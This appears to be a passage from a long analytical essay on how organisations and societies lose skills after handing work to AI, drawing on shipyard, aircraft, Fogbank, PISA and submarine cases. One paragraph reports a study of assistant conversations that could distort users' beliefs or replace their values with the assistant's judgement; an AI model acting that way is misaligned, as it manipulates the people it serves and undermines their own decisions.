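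Losing half the stock doesn't mean working half as well. The model links knowledge to performance through a learning curve:

hours per unit = a × K^(−b)

The constants a and b are estimated from the data. A common rule of thumb in manufacturing is that hours fall by 20% each time K doubles, which makes b about 0.32. Losing half of K then raises the hours per unit by 25%. For the hours to double, K has to fall by about 88%, which takes three and a half years at a λ of 0.95 but seven and a half months at 0.75. The "stated amount" in A should therefore be a fall in performance, and converting a half-life into A requires the learning curve as well as λ.

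The model can also describe partial delegation. Suppose an organisation has done the same amount of work every month for years, so that it gains as much knowledge each month as it loses. AI then takes over 80% of the cases. People gain a fifth as much experience as before, and the stock of knowledge shrinks towards a fifth of its old level. With λ at 0.95, 63% of the stock is left after a year, and an unaided job takes about 16% longer than before. With λ at 0.75, only 22% is left and the job takes about 62% longer. In both cases the slowdown eventually levels off at 68%, because people retain some knowledge by doing the remaining cases. This assumes that people learn nothing from cases done with AI, which is too pessimistic if they really check the results.

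### Estimates from ships, airliners and pizzas

The best-known estimates come from Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained in production fades rapidly and that cumulative output, the usual measure of learning, greatly overstates how much knowledge lasts.

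Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that makes the model best predict the recorded hours across all yards and months. Suppose two yards have each built 100 ships, one mostly in the past six months and the other mostly a year earlier. If experience doesn't fade, both should need the same number of hours for the next ship. If the second yard needs more, λ is below 1. This method works even if no yard shut down, but it assumes that nothing else made the second yard slower.

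*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quoting a summary by the writer Hidalgo, puts the 1990 estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% of knowledge a month. At 25% a month, a yard that stopped work would have 3% of its knowledge left after a year.

Lanier Benkard studied production of Lockheed's L-1011, a wide-body airliner, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). His estimates imply that Lockheed retained about 61% of its experience from one year to the next, losing about 4% a month. Aircraft production is a useful case because orders rise and fall sharply, and a firm that never forgot shouldn't need more hours per plane after a slump than before it.

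The fastest rate comes from pizza stores. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple analysed a year and a half of weekly records from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees. The cost of a pizza fell as the stores gained experience, but they kept only about 83% of their knowledge from week to week, so they lost roughly half within a month. Making pizza is presumably easier to relearn than building ships, and staff in such stores tend not to stay long.

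Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the wartime shipyards using data from original documents in the National Archives. He found much slower forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo summarises Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

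The table applies the same rule-of-thumb learning curve to all these rates, although each industry has its own. The last column shows how long production would have to stop before the work took a third more hours.

| Estimate | Loss per month | Half gone after | Left after a year | A third more hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza stores | About 55% | 4 weeks | Almost nothing | 5 weeks |
| Liberty ships, 1990, fast end | 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | 3 months |
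| Liberty ships, 1990, slow end | 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | 5.5 months |
| Liberty ships, 2007, fast end | 6% | 11 months | 48% | 14 months |
| Lockheed L-1011 | 4% | 17 months | 61% | 22 months |
| Liberty ships, 2007, slow end | 3% | 23 months | 69% | 29 months |
| Liberty ships, 2007, if the rate is zero | 0% | Never | 100% | Never |

So, for the same ships, A could be three months, more than two years or no finite time, depending on which estimate one uses.

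### Whether the factories really forgot

Part of this disagreement is about what the yards were building. When a yard moves from a simple cargo ship to a more complicated vessel, its hours per ship go up even if nobody has forgotten anything. If a researcher counts both as the same product, the yard appears to get slower despite its experience, and the model can fit that only with a lower λ. Thompson's archive data let him allow for changes in the mix of ships, which is a good reason to prefer his estimate to the earlier one.

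The learning side of the model has a similar problem. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examines Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose substantially. Much of the rise coincided with more equipment per worker and lower-quality ships, which were more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews. If new cranes and hasty welding explain some of the early gains, the rise in output per worker overstates how much the yard learned.

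Changes in equipment investment can also distort the estimate of forgetting. In the model, a yard with a λ below 1 stops improving once it loses as much knowledge each month as it gains. A yard that stops buying cranes also stops improving, and the two look much the same on a graph of hours per ship.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who proposed more ordinary explanations than forgetting for aircraft production costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s and knew what went wrong on the production line. Parts run short when orders pick up, and airlines with grounded planes may demand spare parts, which workers then take from unfinished aircraft. Once the researchers included strikes, parts shortages and grounded planes, their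 model followed the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting. Lockheed's figures on parts shortages weren't available, so they used a substitute measure for the L-1011, and the estimated effect of forgetting shrank there too.

They also found that costs at both manufacturers rose slightly just before and after a strike and soon returned to normal, which they attribute to individual workers getting rusty. This counts against very fast forgetting but can't settle whether organisations forget slowly, and slow forgetting matters more for work that people give up for years. At Benkard's estimate of a 4% loss a month, a two-month stoppage would raise the hours per plane by less than 3% on the rule-of-thumb curve, so his estimate also predicts a slight rise. At 25% a month the rise would be about 20%, which would be easy to see. Supervisors and managers also took the strikers'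 places on the line, so the organisation never fully stopped practising.

Staff turnover also causes forgetting, because employees who leave take knowledge with them. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their workers to compare this loss with the fading of skills among those who stayed. They found that departures contributed twice as much to forgetting. If those two effects make up all the forgetting, keeping every employee would have prevented two-thirds of it, and retraining alone could have prevented at most a third.

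This result is a reason not to combine a company-wide rate of forgetting with separate rates for its causes. A λ estimated from a company's output already includes the effects of workers losing skill and of workers leaving. Multiplying it by a decay rate for individuals and then subtracting more for cohort replacement would count the same loss two or three times. It is better to use either the company-wide rate or the separate rates. The separate rates are probably better for AI, because delegating a task changes how much people practise long before it changes how often they resign.

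The standard model also spreads the loss evenly over time, but departures often come in batches, for example when a firm closes an office or offers early retirement. One resignation can also matter more than 20 others if that person held knowledge nobody else had. An organisation might lose almost nothing for five years and then a great deal in a week. The average rate, λ, would describe neither period well, so a manager should probably treat it as a rough guide and watch how many people can still do each task.

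### Fogbank

The Liberty yards and Lockheed kept producing, so their records can't show what happens after an organisation stops production for a decade. This happened in the United States with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more of the material.

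In March 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how Fogbank, a warhead material, was made in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. NNSA recognised the problem in 2000 and listed Fogbank among the greatest risks to its warhead refurbishment programme. It planned to relearn the process but, according to GAO, didn't carry out the plan effectively. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent nearly $70 million fixing the production problems.

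| Year | Step | Years since production ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Production ends | 0 |
| 2000 | NNSA identifies the loss of knowledge as a major risk | 11 |
| 2007 | A new plant makes the material, but it has defects | 18 |
| 2008 | Usable production resumes | 19 |

The 11 years to the first warning include both A and the hidden time (B), which can't be separated because no one tried to make the material on a production scale in between. The discovery of the loss could be dated to either 2000 or 2007. In 2000 NNSA knew it had lost people and records, but it still expected to recover the method because it had made the material before. Only the defective batches showed how much was missing. The detection lag (D) is therefore 11 years for the risk and about 18 for the full extent of the loss.

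Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, explained the defects in its own journal in 2009. The old process had worked partly because one of the ingredients contained an impurity. The modern process removed the impurity by cleaning that ingredient more thoroughly, and the material came out defective. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or told their successors.

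The agency didn't strictly forget this fact, because it had never known it. It lost a set of conditions that happened to produce good material, and nobody had to understand those conditions as long as production continued. Better records of the official procedure wouldn't have helped much. A few experienced workers might have noticed earlier that something was wrong, and a full chemical analysis of the original ingredients would have given the new team a place to look.

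### What carries over to AI

Fogbank's old production line worked well enough to hide a gap in knowledge, and an AI system can do the same. Suppose the port's software learned from ten years of plans made by hand. It may keep heavy containers off the soft end of the quay because the old planners did, long after the last person who knew about the ground has retired. If the port then strengthens the quay, the software may needlessly go on keeping them off. If a new supplier's software doesn't keep them off soft ground, nobody will know that it should. The depreciation model doesn't detect this kind of loss while the software runs, because the hours per plan stay low.

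Removing an AI system doesn't restore the earlier way of working. Frimpong expects staff to go on applying the system's categories and cut-off points as informal good practice after their employer withdraws it. These procedures would then outlast both the AI and the people who understood the work before it was introduced.

AI could also slow forgetting. People rarely write down why they did something, but an assistant that takes part in the work can record every draft, question and correction with almost no extra work, and a new employee can search that record in plain language. At the port, a planner's correction from 2027 ("not there, the ground is soft") might still be available in 2040. This would help most with unwritten methods and with files full of forgotten abbreviations. In the model, this means a higher λ.

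How much higher depends on what people still contribute. A log of the port's planning is valuable in the first years, when experienced planners challenge the software's proposals. Once they accept nearly all of them, the log contains few human reasons for the plans. An AI system can generate an explanation afterwards, but it may be a plausible guess, and by then few people can tell. Frimpong also warns that an organisation may store a system's classifications and risk scores in its databases as if they were facts. A later team that tries to relearn the work from those files would also learn the system's mistakes. If the records are on a supplier's servers, the port may lose them at the same time as the software.

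Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how fast organisations forget is thin. Besides Amazon's recruiting software, Frimpong discusses the Dutch tax authority's use of a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. By 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is good evidence that withdrawing a system doesn't end its consequences, but it concerns redress and public trust and doesn't show whether the officials had become worse at judging claims themselves.

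There seems to be no published estimate of λ for an organisation that has handed work to AI. The more careful industrial studies suggest a monthly loss of between zero and 6%, but applying that range to a law firm or a ministry is an assumption. The range may be too low for offices with high turnover, as the pizza-store data suggest, and too high for those where AI keeps good records. A firm that already logs its unaided work could estimate its own λ by also recording how long each case takes, provided it starts before the unaided cases run out. Researchers used the same two series, output and hours, for the shipyards.

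## When official statistics and surveys would show a loss

Nobody can test a whole society by switching the AI off, so the hidden time (B) depends on when the next survey takes place, how long its results take to appear, and how many years of results people need to tell a decline from chance. The recognition time (C) then depends largely on how long people argue about the cause.

### A calendar of the main series

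The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs two international tests that measure skills directly. PISA covers science, reading and mathematics among 15-year-olds, and the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving among people aged 16 to 65. People take these tests without a chatbot, so the scores show unassisted performance.

Researchers have no comparable test for a public's influence over decisions, so they use substitutes. Two of these are voter turnout and labour's share of income, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The European Social Survey asks people how far their political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to rate its elections, courts, parliament and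 other institutions.

The last column of the table gives the earliest possible dates, because they are calculated as if people began handing work to AI in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT first became available.

| Series | Interval | Latest data | Time to publication | First results that could include an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | Three years, now four | 2025 | 9 to 20 months | September 2026 |
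| Survey of Adult Skills | Ten years | 2022–23 | About 20 months | About the end of 2034 |
| Labour's share of US income | Quarterly | 2026 | One to three months | Mid-2023 |
| Turnout in US presidential elections | Four years | November 2024 | Weeks | November 2024 |
| European Social Survey | Two years | 2025–26 | Up to about a year | 2024 |
| V-Dem ratings | Yearly | 2025 | About three months | March 2024 |

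The adult survey has by far the longest gap. The OECD (2024) tested around 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, and published the results on 10 December 2024. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, expects to repeat the study every ten years. If the next round keeps to that interval and takes as long to process, the countries that took part in 2022–23 will get new results around the end of 2034, almost 12 years after the delegation date.

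In Italy, work on the survey began in 2018, according to *PIAAC Survey* by INAPP, one of the Italian bodies that ran it. The pandemic delayed the pilot from April 2020 to 2021. Interviewers collected the main data from September 2022 to spring 2023, and checking the data took until August 2024. Faster checks might bring the 2034 date forward by a year, but most of the wait comes from the ten-year interval between surveys.

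Few adults can have relied on a chatbot for long by spring 2023, so the survey's results are a useful baseline for how well people could read and calculate just before AI tools spread. Eight countries may get their next measurement sooner, because they are taking part in a further round between 2025 and 2029, according to the Slovenian Institute for Adult Education's *Meeting of national coordinators and lead partners of the second cycle*. Slovenia is one of them, but it last took part in 2014–15, according to the OECD's *The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, so its next comparison will cover a pandemic and a decade of social media as well as AI.

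PISA took place roughly every three years until 2025 and is now moving to a four-year cycle, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The next tests are therefore due in 2029, with results around 2030.

The average wait for the next test is half the interval between tests. Adding the time to publication gives an average B of about 3.2 years for PISA and 6.7 years for the adult survey, provided the first test after the loss detects it. A loss just after a test could take more than five years to appear in PISA and almost 12 in the adult survey.

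### What the 2025 school tests show

The OECD (2026) published the PISA 2025 results in September 2026, based on 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Average scores in reading and mathematics across OECD countries were the lowest on record. One student in five was a low performer in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022.

| Subject | OECD average, 2025 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015 |
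|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 461 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | 463 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | 482 | No significant change | −7 |

Students at this age gain roughly 20 points in a year of schooling, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Reading scores have therefore fallen by well over a year's learning in a decade, and half of that fall came after 2022.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the 2022 test scores can serve as a baseline. Reading scores then fell as much in three years as they had in the previous seven, which could suggest a new cause.

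The mathematics results make that less convincing. Scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018. They fell about 13 points between 2015 and 2022, presumably almost all after 2018, and another 9 between 2022 and 2025. That is about three points a year since 2018, both before and after ChatGPT. Science scores didn't fall after 2022, although students can use a chatbot for science homework as easily as for an essay.

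The students who took the PISA tests in 2025 were born around 2009 and were about 13 when ChatGPT appeared, so they had learned to read without it. Those who take the tests in 2029 were about nine when it appeared. They will be the first PISA students to have had chatbots throughout secondary school, so any never-skilling should be easier to see in their scores. Their results will appear more than seven years after the delegation date.

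### How many years it takes to tell a trend from noise

A survey as large as PISA can establish that scores fell between two rounds. It takes longer to show that a series is on a downward path and hasn't just had a bad year or two. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how long for monthly measurements of ozone and ultraviolet radiation, and their method also works for other data:

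n = (3.3 × s/b × √((1 + f)/(1 − f)))^(2/3)

Here n is the number of years of data needed, b is the change per year, s is the standard deviation of the monthly deviations from the trend, and f is the correlation between one month's deviation and the next. A high f increases the years of data needed because a run of bad months can look like a trend. The 3.3 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real trend at the usual 5% significance level.

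Most social statistics come out less often than monthly. With m readings a year, the same theory requires multiplying everything inside the outer brackets by √(12/m). The table applies this to a series with s = 2 and f = 0.3.

| Change per year | Monthly readings | Quarterly readings | Yearly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 9.9 years |
| 0.5 points | 6.9 years | 9.9 years | 15.7 years |
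| 0.2 points | 12.6 years | 18.2 years | 29 years |

If a measure taken once a year began to fall by 0.2 points a year in 2023, researchers probably couldn't be sure of the decline until about 2052. By then the measure would have fallen almost six points.

The table often makes monthly data look better than they are, because it uses the same f for every interval. If bad years tend to follow bad years, neighbouring months will be even more alike than neighbouring years. A correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next corresponds to about 0.9 between months. At that value, detecting a one-point change takes 9.5 years with monthly readings, hardly less than with yearly ones. More frequent readings help most when the noise comes from sampling different people each time, and little when it comes from recessions that last for years.

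Labour's share of income has this problem. Suppose the business cycle typically moves it by one point either way (s = 1), the correlation between years is 0.7, and AI lowers it by 0.2 points a year. Detecting the trend would then take about 26 years of data. If AI lowered it by one point a year, nine years would be enough. These values are invented, but they show why a series published quarterly can still have a long B.

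A decline in voter turnout would take even longer to confirm. If turnout varies by three points between presidential elections for reasons unrelated to AI, and its underlying level falls by half a point a year, confirming the decline would take about 27 years, or seven elections.

Reading scores pose a different problem because they were already falling before chatbots existed. A loss caused by AI would appear only as a steeper fall, so researchers would have to compare the slope before 2023 with the slope after it. If both records are equally long, each has to be about 1.26 times as long as the formula gives, so a wait of 9.9 years becomes 12.5.

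The formula also assumes a steady change from the start. People took up AI gradually, so any effect was probably small in the first years and would take longer to detect than these figures suggest.

A new series has few past readings from which to estimate the formula's s and f. In an example from Weatherhead and colleagues, detecting a trend in ozone at Tateno, Japan, should take about 14 years. With only two years of readings to estimate f, the calculated time could have been anywhere from 9 to 20 years.

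### Cuts and changes of method

A change in data collection can extend the wait further. Weatherhead and colleagues found that if a new instrument or question shifts the results by an unknown amount halfway through the record, detecting a trend takes roughly 50% longer. The 9.9 years in the table would become about 15. The Census Bureau's new wording for its question about firms' AI use is a change of this kind.

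Running the old and new methods side by side removes most of the problem, because it shows how much the change in method shifts the results. The European Social Survey planned to do this in its 2025–26 round as it moved from home interviews to self-completed questionnaires.

Missing data do less damage, because one missing month hardly affects a ten-year trend. The US government shutdown in October and November 2025 stopped a month's collection of the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, so there is no official rate for October 2025.

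Staff cuts could matter more. In March 2025 the US Education Department announced layoffs of nearly everyone at the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs PISA in the United States. American students still took the 2025 tests, and their results appeared alongside other countries' results. But a much smaller office may struggle to run the old and new methods side by side the next time the method changes.

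### Why finding the cause takes longer

Even a clear fall doesn't show what caused it. Reading scores in OECD countries peaked around 2012, and the OECD still finds no single explanation for the decline. Its analysis of the 2025 results describes changes at several levels that may have added up:

- Students had the most trouble with long texts, and the share who raced through simple sentences and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.
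- Teachers spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, compared with 13% in 2018.
- Schools had more pupils who needed extra help, and principals reported less use of data to plan improvements.
- Young people read less for pleasure, and the share of fourth-grade pupils absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

AI isn't among the causes in that analysis. The OECD also points out in its summary of the results that the decline began before the pandemic in many countries, which means it began before chatbots.

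Lower effort, rather than lost skill, may explain part of the fall. In most countries, students reported putting less effort into the 2025 test than students did in 2022 or 2018. Reduced effort could also explain the Polish colonoscopy results.

Hannon blamed both AI and social media for the decline in the Wall Street Journal report *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says*. However, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, attributed the hasty reading described in the report to digitalisation and screen use, which started long before chatbots.

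In the PISA results, students who said they didn't use AI to draft written assignments scored higher than those who did. But students who find writing hard have more reason to let AI do it, so their scores might have been lower anyway. Hannon also describes a study of 26,811 students in one Chinese county, which found that AI use raised homework grades while closed-book exam results fell sharply. This is better evidence of lost or missing skill because it compares work done with and without help. It also shows how rising homework grades could reassure a school while its students learn less.

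Differences between groups of students don't show whether AI caused the decline either. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from better-off families and by only 4 among disadvantaged students. AI could explain this gap if better-off students use chatbots more, but so could a larger drop in reading for pleasure among families that used to read the most.

The pandemic shows how hard it can be to attribute a fall in scores to a cause, even with better data. Researchers know when schools closed in each country and for how long. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading score fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Schools in Colombia and Costa Rica closed for around 20 weeks, yet reading fell by about 9 points in Colombia and didn't change significantly in Costa Rica. AI use has no such clear start date, and no country has a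 record of how much schoolwork each student handed over to AI.

More analysis of the 2025 PISA data is due in 2027, including full results in May from a new test of problem solving with digital tools. This analysis may help rule out some explanations, but PISA has only one interval between tests since ChatGPT appeared. The 2029 tests will provide a second, with results around 2030. An education ministry could get an answer sooner by restricting chatbots in randomly chosen schools and testing all students a year or two later.

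The time it takes to identify the cause counts toward C only to the extent that the remedy depends on the cause. A ministry can hire more reading teachers without knowing why scores fell, but banning phones won't restore skills that students lost to chatbots. Where the cause matters, the four years between the 2026 and 2030 results are an optimistic estimate of C, and the decline in reading suggests it could be ten years or more.

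### Whether these figures measure influence

Turnout and expert ratings may not fall when people lose influence. Suppose 65% of a country's citizens vote at every election, and over 20 years its ministers come to accept nearly everything an AI system recommends on taxes, hospitals and policing. The recommendations are much the same whichever party wins. Votes then have little effect on these policies, but turnout stays at 65% because it measures only how many people vote. In this example B never ends, and a longer record of turnout wouldn't reveal the loss.

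Turnout can also change for unrelated reasons. People may not vote because they are content or because they have given up, and a close contest can raise turnout whether or not much depends on the result.

Labour's share of income is closer to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it partly reflects how much employers need people. A sustained fall would be a reason to worry about workers' bargaining power before anyone saw a change in politics. But the share can also fall because a few companies gain the power to raise prices. It could also hold steady while most people lose influence, if a small group of highly paid AI engineers earned what everyone else had lost.

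Survey questions about having a say measure what people believe, so they would detect a loss that people can feel, such as when a government openly ignores protests. They are less likely to detect a loss that leaves daily life comfortable. AccComp's accountants didn't notice their own decline, and citizens get far less feedback on their influence than accountants get on a balance sheet. Scores can also fall without any real loss, for example among supporters of a party that has just lost an election.

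V-Dem's experts can judge things that a count would miss, such as whether a parliament really questions ministers. But they see laws, trials and debates more easily than the advice behind a decision. A parliament that votes freely on bills written and analysed by AI could keep a high rating. The ratings are probably better at detecting an elected leader's attack on the courts than a gradual shift of decisions to software, because the experts have to know about the shift before they can rate it.

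PISA and the adult survey avoid this problem because they measure what they are meant to, which is skill. But a public can keep its skills while losing influence, so a society might detect a loss of skill within a few years without ever measuring the loss of influence.

### More direct measures

A better measure, used by political scientists, is whether policy changes when citizens want it to. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences with what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the wishes of the affluent and of organised interest groups, they found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influenced policy.

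Their article appeared in 2014, 12 years after the last of those decisions. Even a good measure of influence can therefore have a long B if researchers have to collect old polls and trace what became of each proposal. AI tools could speed up that work considerably. The result also shows the need for a baseline. If ordinary citizens had little influence before AI, a low figure in 2035 wouldn't by itself show a loss.

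Researchers can also look for signs of lost control in how people use AI. Anthropic's 2026 study *Who's in Charge?* searched 1.5 million conversations with its Claude assistant for exchanges that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their values with the assistant's judgement, or lead them to act against those values. One possible example is sending a partner a message written entirely by the AI. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but conversations with the potential for such harm became more common over time. Users rated these conversations higher than others, so complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem.

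The study's great advantage is speed, since a company can repeat it every month. But the researchers saw only the conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what people did afterwards or whether those people would have decided differently on their own. The increase might also reflect a change in who uses Claude and for what. The study concerns people's control over their own beliefs and choices, which is fairly different from a public's influence over its government. It gives no value for A or B for a whole society.

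Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole systems, such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and ordinary capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. These would show how much people have delegated, and when, more than how much capacity they have lost, because someone who hands over a decision may still be able to take it back.

Governments could measure part of that ability directly. An agency that uses AI to recommend decisions on benefits could record how often officials change the recommendation, but a falling rate might only mean the software had improved. The agency would learn more by having officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. If their decisions differed from the software's and the agency still followed the software every time, the officials would have little influence left, even if they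 still formally approved each decision.

All these measures would start late. An indicator that began in 2027, with one reading a year and the noise and correlation in the table above, would need until about 2036 to confirm a decline of one point a year. It would also have no readings from before 2023, so it couldn't show how much influence people had already lost before it began.

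## How long lost ability takes to rebuild

The time needed to rebuild a lost ability depends mostly on whether the people who remain once had it. Those who did can usually relearn it quickly, while those who never had it need the full training. An organisation that has lost an ability may first have to find people who can teach it.

### Relearning a skill

People generally need less practice to relearn a skill than they needed to learn it. Psychologists call the difference savings:

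savings = 1 − (practice needed to relearn ÷ practice needed to learn)

If a task took 20 sessions to learn and eight to relearn, the savings are 60%. A 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, cited in Gawron's *The Doing* (2019), found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of trials. The time a lapsed worker needs to rebuild a skill (R) would then typically be less than half the original training time.

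Pilots can regain lost skill even faster. In a 1971 study that Gawron describes, the performance of commercial pilots declined for about five and a half years after they qualified, but they regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air. Recovery does take longer after a longer break, however. People who had trained for simulated space missions recovered faster after 30 days away than after 200.

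Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, tested whether teams relearn differently from individuals. They trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a computer simulation of an oil-rig disaster. Each student practised alone, controlling all the rescue vehicles and crews, and in a team, controlling a third of them. Training took five hours over two days, and the students returned for a two-hour session an average of 73 days later.

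| Average score (maximum 600) | End of training | First mission back | Third mission back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 141 | 86 | 162 |
| Teams | 279 | 211 | 299 |

Both groups passed their old scores within two hours, so their savings were at least 60%. Teams didn't recover significantly faster than individuals.

The order of the missions mattered more. Teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points lower than at the end of training, while teams whose members first did a ten-minute mission alone scored 35 points lower. Starting with a team mission didn't similarly help people's individual scores. With only 27 teams, the size of the effect is uncertain. But an employer calling a team back to manual work might benefit from letting everyone practise the whole job alone first.

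If the invented port's former planners were still available, and retraining them took half of the five years that a new team needs, R would fall to two and a half years. With a detection lag of eight years, the port would have its ability back after ten and a half years, before the software contract ends in year 12. This assumes that the time saved in relearning after breaks from flying lessons and a simulation would also apply to planners who stopped years ago, but most of those breaks lasted months.

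Quick relearning can also be an argument for letting a skill lapse. A 1973 survey of US Army aviators suggested that excusing pilots from flying and retraining them later would produce better pilots for less money than the usual practice flights. This works when pilots have time for a refresher course before they need the skill, but not when their instruments fail over the sea.

### Training people who never had the skill

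People who never learned a skill have no savings, so R is the full training time. Three professions show how long that can be:

- **Airline pilots:** since 2013 the FAA has required first officers to hold a certificate that normally takes 1,500 hours of flying.
- **Gastroenterologists:** American doctors who specialise in the digestive system complete four years of medical school, then three years of residency and three of specialist training under the standards of the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education.
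- **Solicitors:** the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales requires two years of qualifying work experience, as well as a degree or its equivalent and two sets of assessments.

These figures overstate R for a single task handed to AI. A gastroenterologist who has always used detection software doesn't need to repeat medical school to learn to find growths without it. But official minimums can understate how long it takes to become an expert. Each doctor in the Polish colonoscopy study had done more than 2,000 examinations, which would take almost seven years at 300 a year.

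An employer also needs teachers. Suppose one planner who still knows the work can train four others in two years, and each of the five can then do the same. The port would have five planners after two years, 25 after four and 125 after six. If it started with ten teachers, it would have 250 planners after four years. Starting with one teacher instead of ten therefore delays a workforce of 100 by only about two years, but with none the port can't begin unless it finds teachers elsewhere.

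### How the US Navy brought back the sextant

Outsiders can preserve a skill that an organisation gives up. One example is celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars. The US Navy dropped it because GPS was easier and more accurate.

Accounts differ on when the U.S. Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, says the Navy's university training programme stopped in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, says the Academy's courses ended in 1998. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) also puts the Academy's cut in the late 1990s, and says the fleet ended all its training in 2006. The Academy may have cut the full course first and dropped what remained later.

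Training for officers returned in 2011, and the Academy resumed teaching in summer 2015. Its instructors worried about cyberattacks and the lack of a backup for GPS, though Arneson notes that ordinary electrical or satellite failures are more likely. The Navy planned to start training enlisted sailors in autumn 2016, according to ExecutiveGov, and the first Academy class to receive the new instruction was due to graduate in 2017.

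The Navy could draw on people who had kept using or teaching celestial navigation. ExecutiveGov reports that one instructor, Captain Timothy Tisch, offered his materials to help the Academy restore the course. The Los Angeles Times (2015) describes a retired Navy captain who had founded a navigation non-profit in the early 1980s, and a company that still sold sextants, mostly to yachtsmen who wanted a backup. The Academy's offshore sailing team navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda. Officers who had learned the method before the cuts were probably also still serving.

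R is about six years, counting from the return of officer training in 2011 to the graduation of the first Academy class. However, the Academy restored only three hours of "celestial familiarization" within a larger navigation course, and Ocean Navigator points out that the syllabus leaves out the core work with a sextant. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year get some practical experience on summer cruises, but that falls far short of an Academy instructor's standard for a skilled navigator, who can fix a ship's position to within about a mile and a half. The six years therefore measure how long the Navy took to bring back lessons, and R for a fleet that could cross an ocean without GPS could be much longer.

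### Britain's gap between submarine programmes

Britain had to relearn how to build nuclear submarines while building the Astute class. *Learning from Experience* (2011), by the American research organisation RAND, examined the Astute programme for the Ministry of Defence. When work on the Astute began in earnest, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard.

| Date | Step |
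|---|---|
| February 1993 | Work begins on the hull of the last Vanguard-class submarine |
| March 1997 | The ministry signs a contract for the first three Astutes |
| November 1999 | The last Vanguard-class submarine enters service |
| January 2001 | Work begins on the first Astute's hull |
| August 2002 | The project proves to be more than three years late |
| 2003 | The ministry brings in American designers |
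| June 2007 | The yard launches the first Astute |
| August 2010 | The Royal Navy commissions it |

Employment at the shipyard in Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard built surface ships in the meantime, which kept some people in work but gave them little practice at designing or building submarines. Suppliers of specialised parts left the industry. The ministry also cut its own staff at the yard from about 50 to four, so it was slow to find out how badly the work was going.

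Some of the lost knowledge had never been in the drawings, which gave little detail. Barrow's craftsmen had relied on experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. New design software eventually produced much more detailed instructions, but the workforce then had to learn to follow them.

About 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, worked on the project, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow. They helped with the detailed drawings and taught the yard newer construction methods, and one of their colleagues eventually became project director. The makers of Fogbank, the warhead material, had no foreign company to ask for help.

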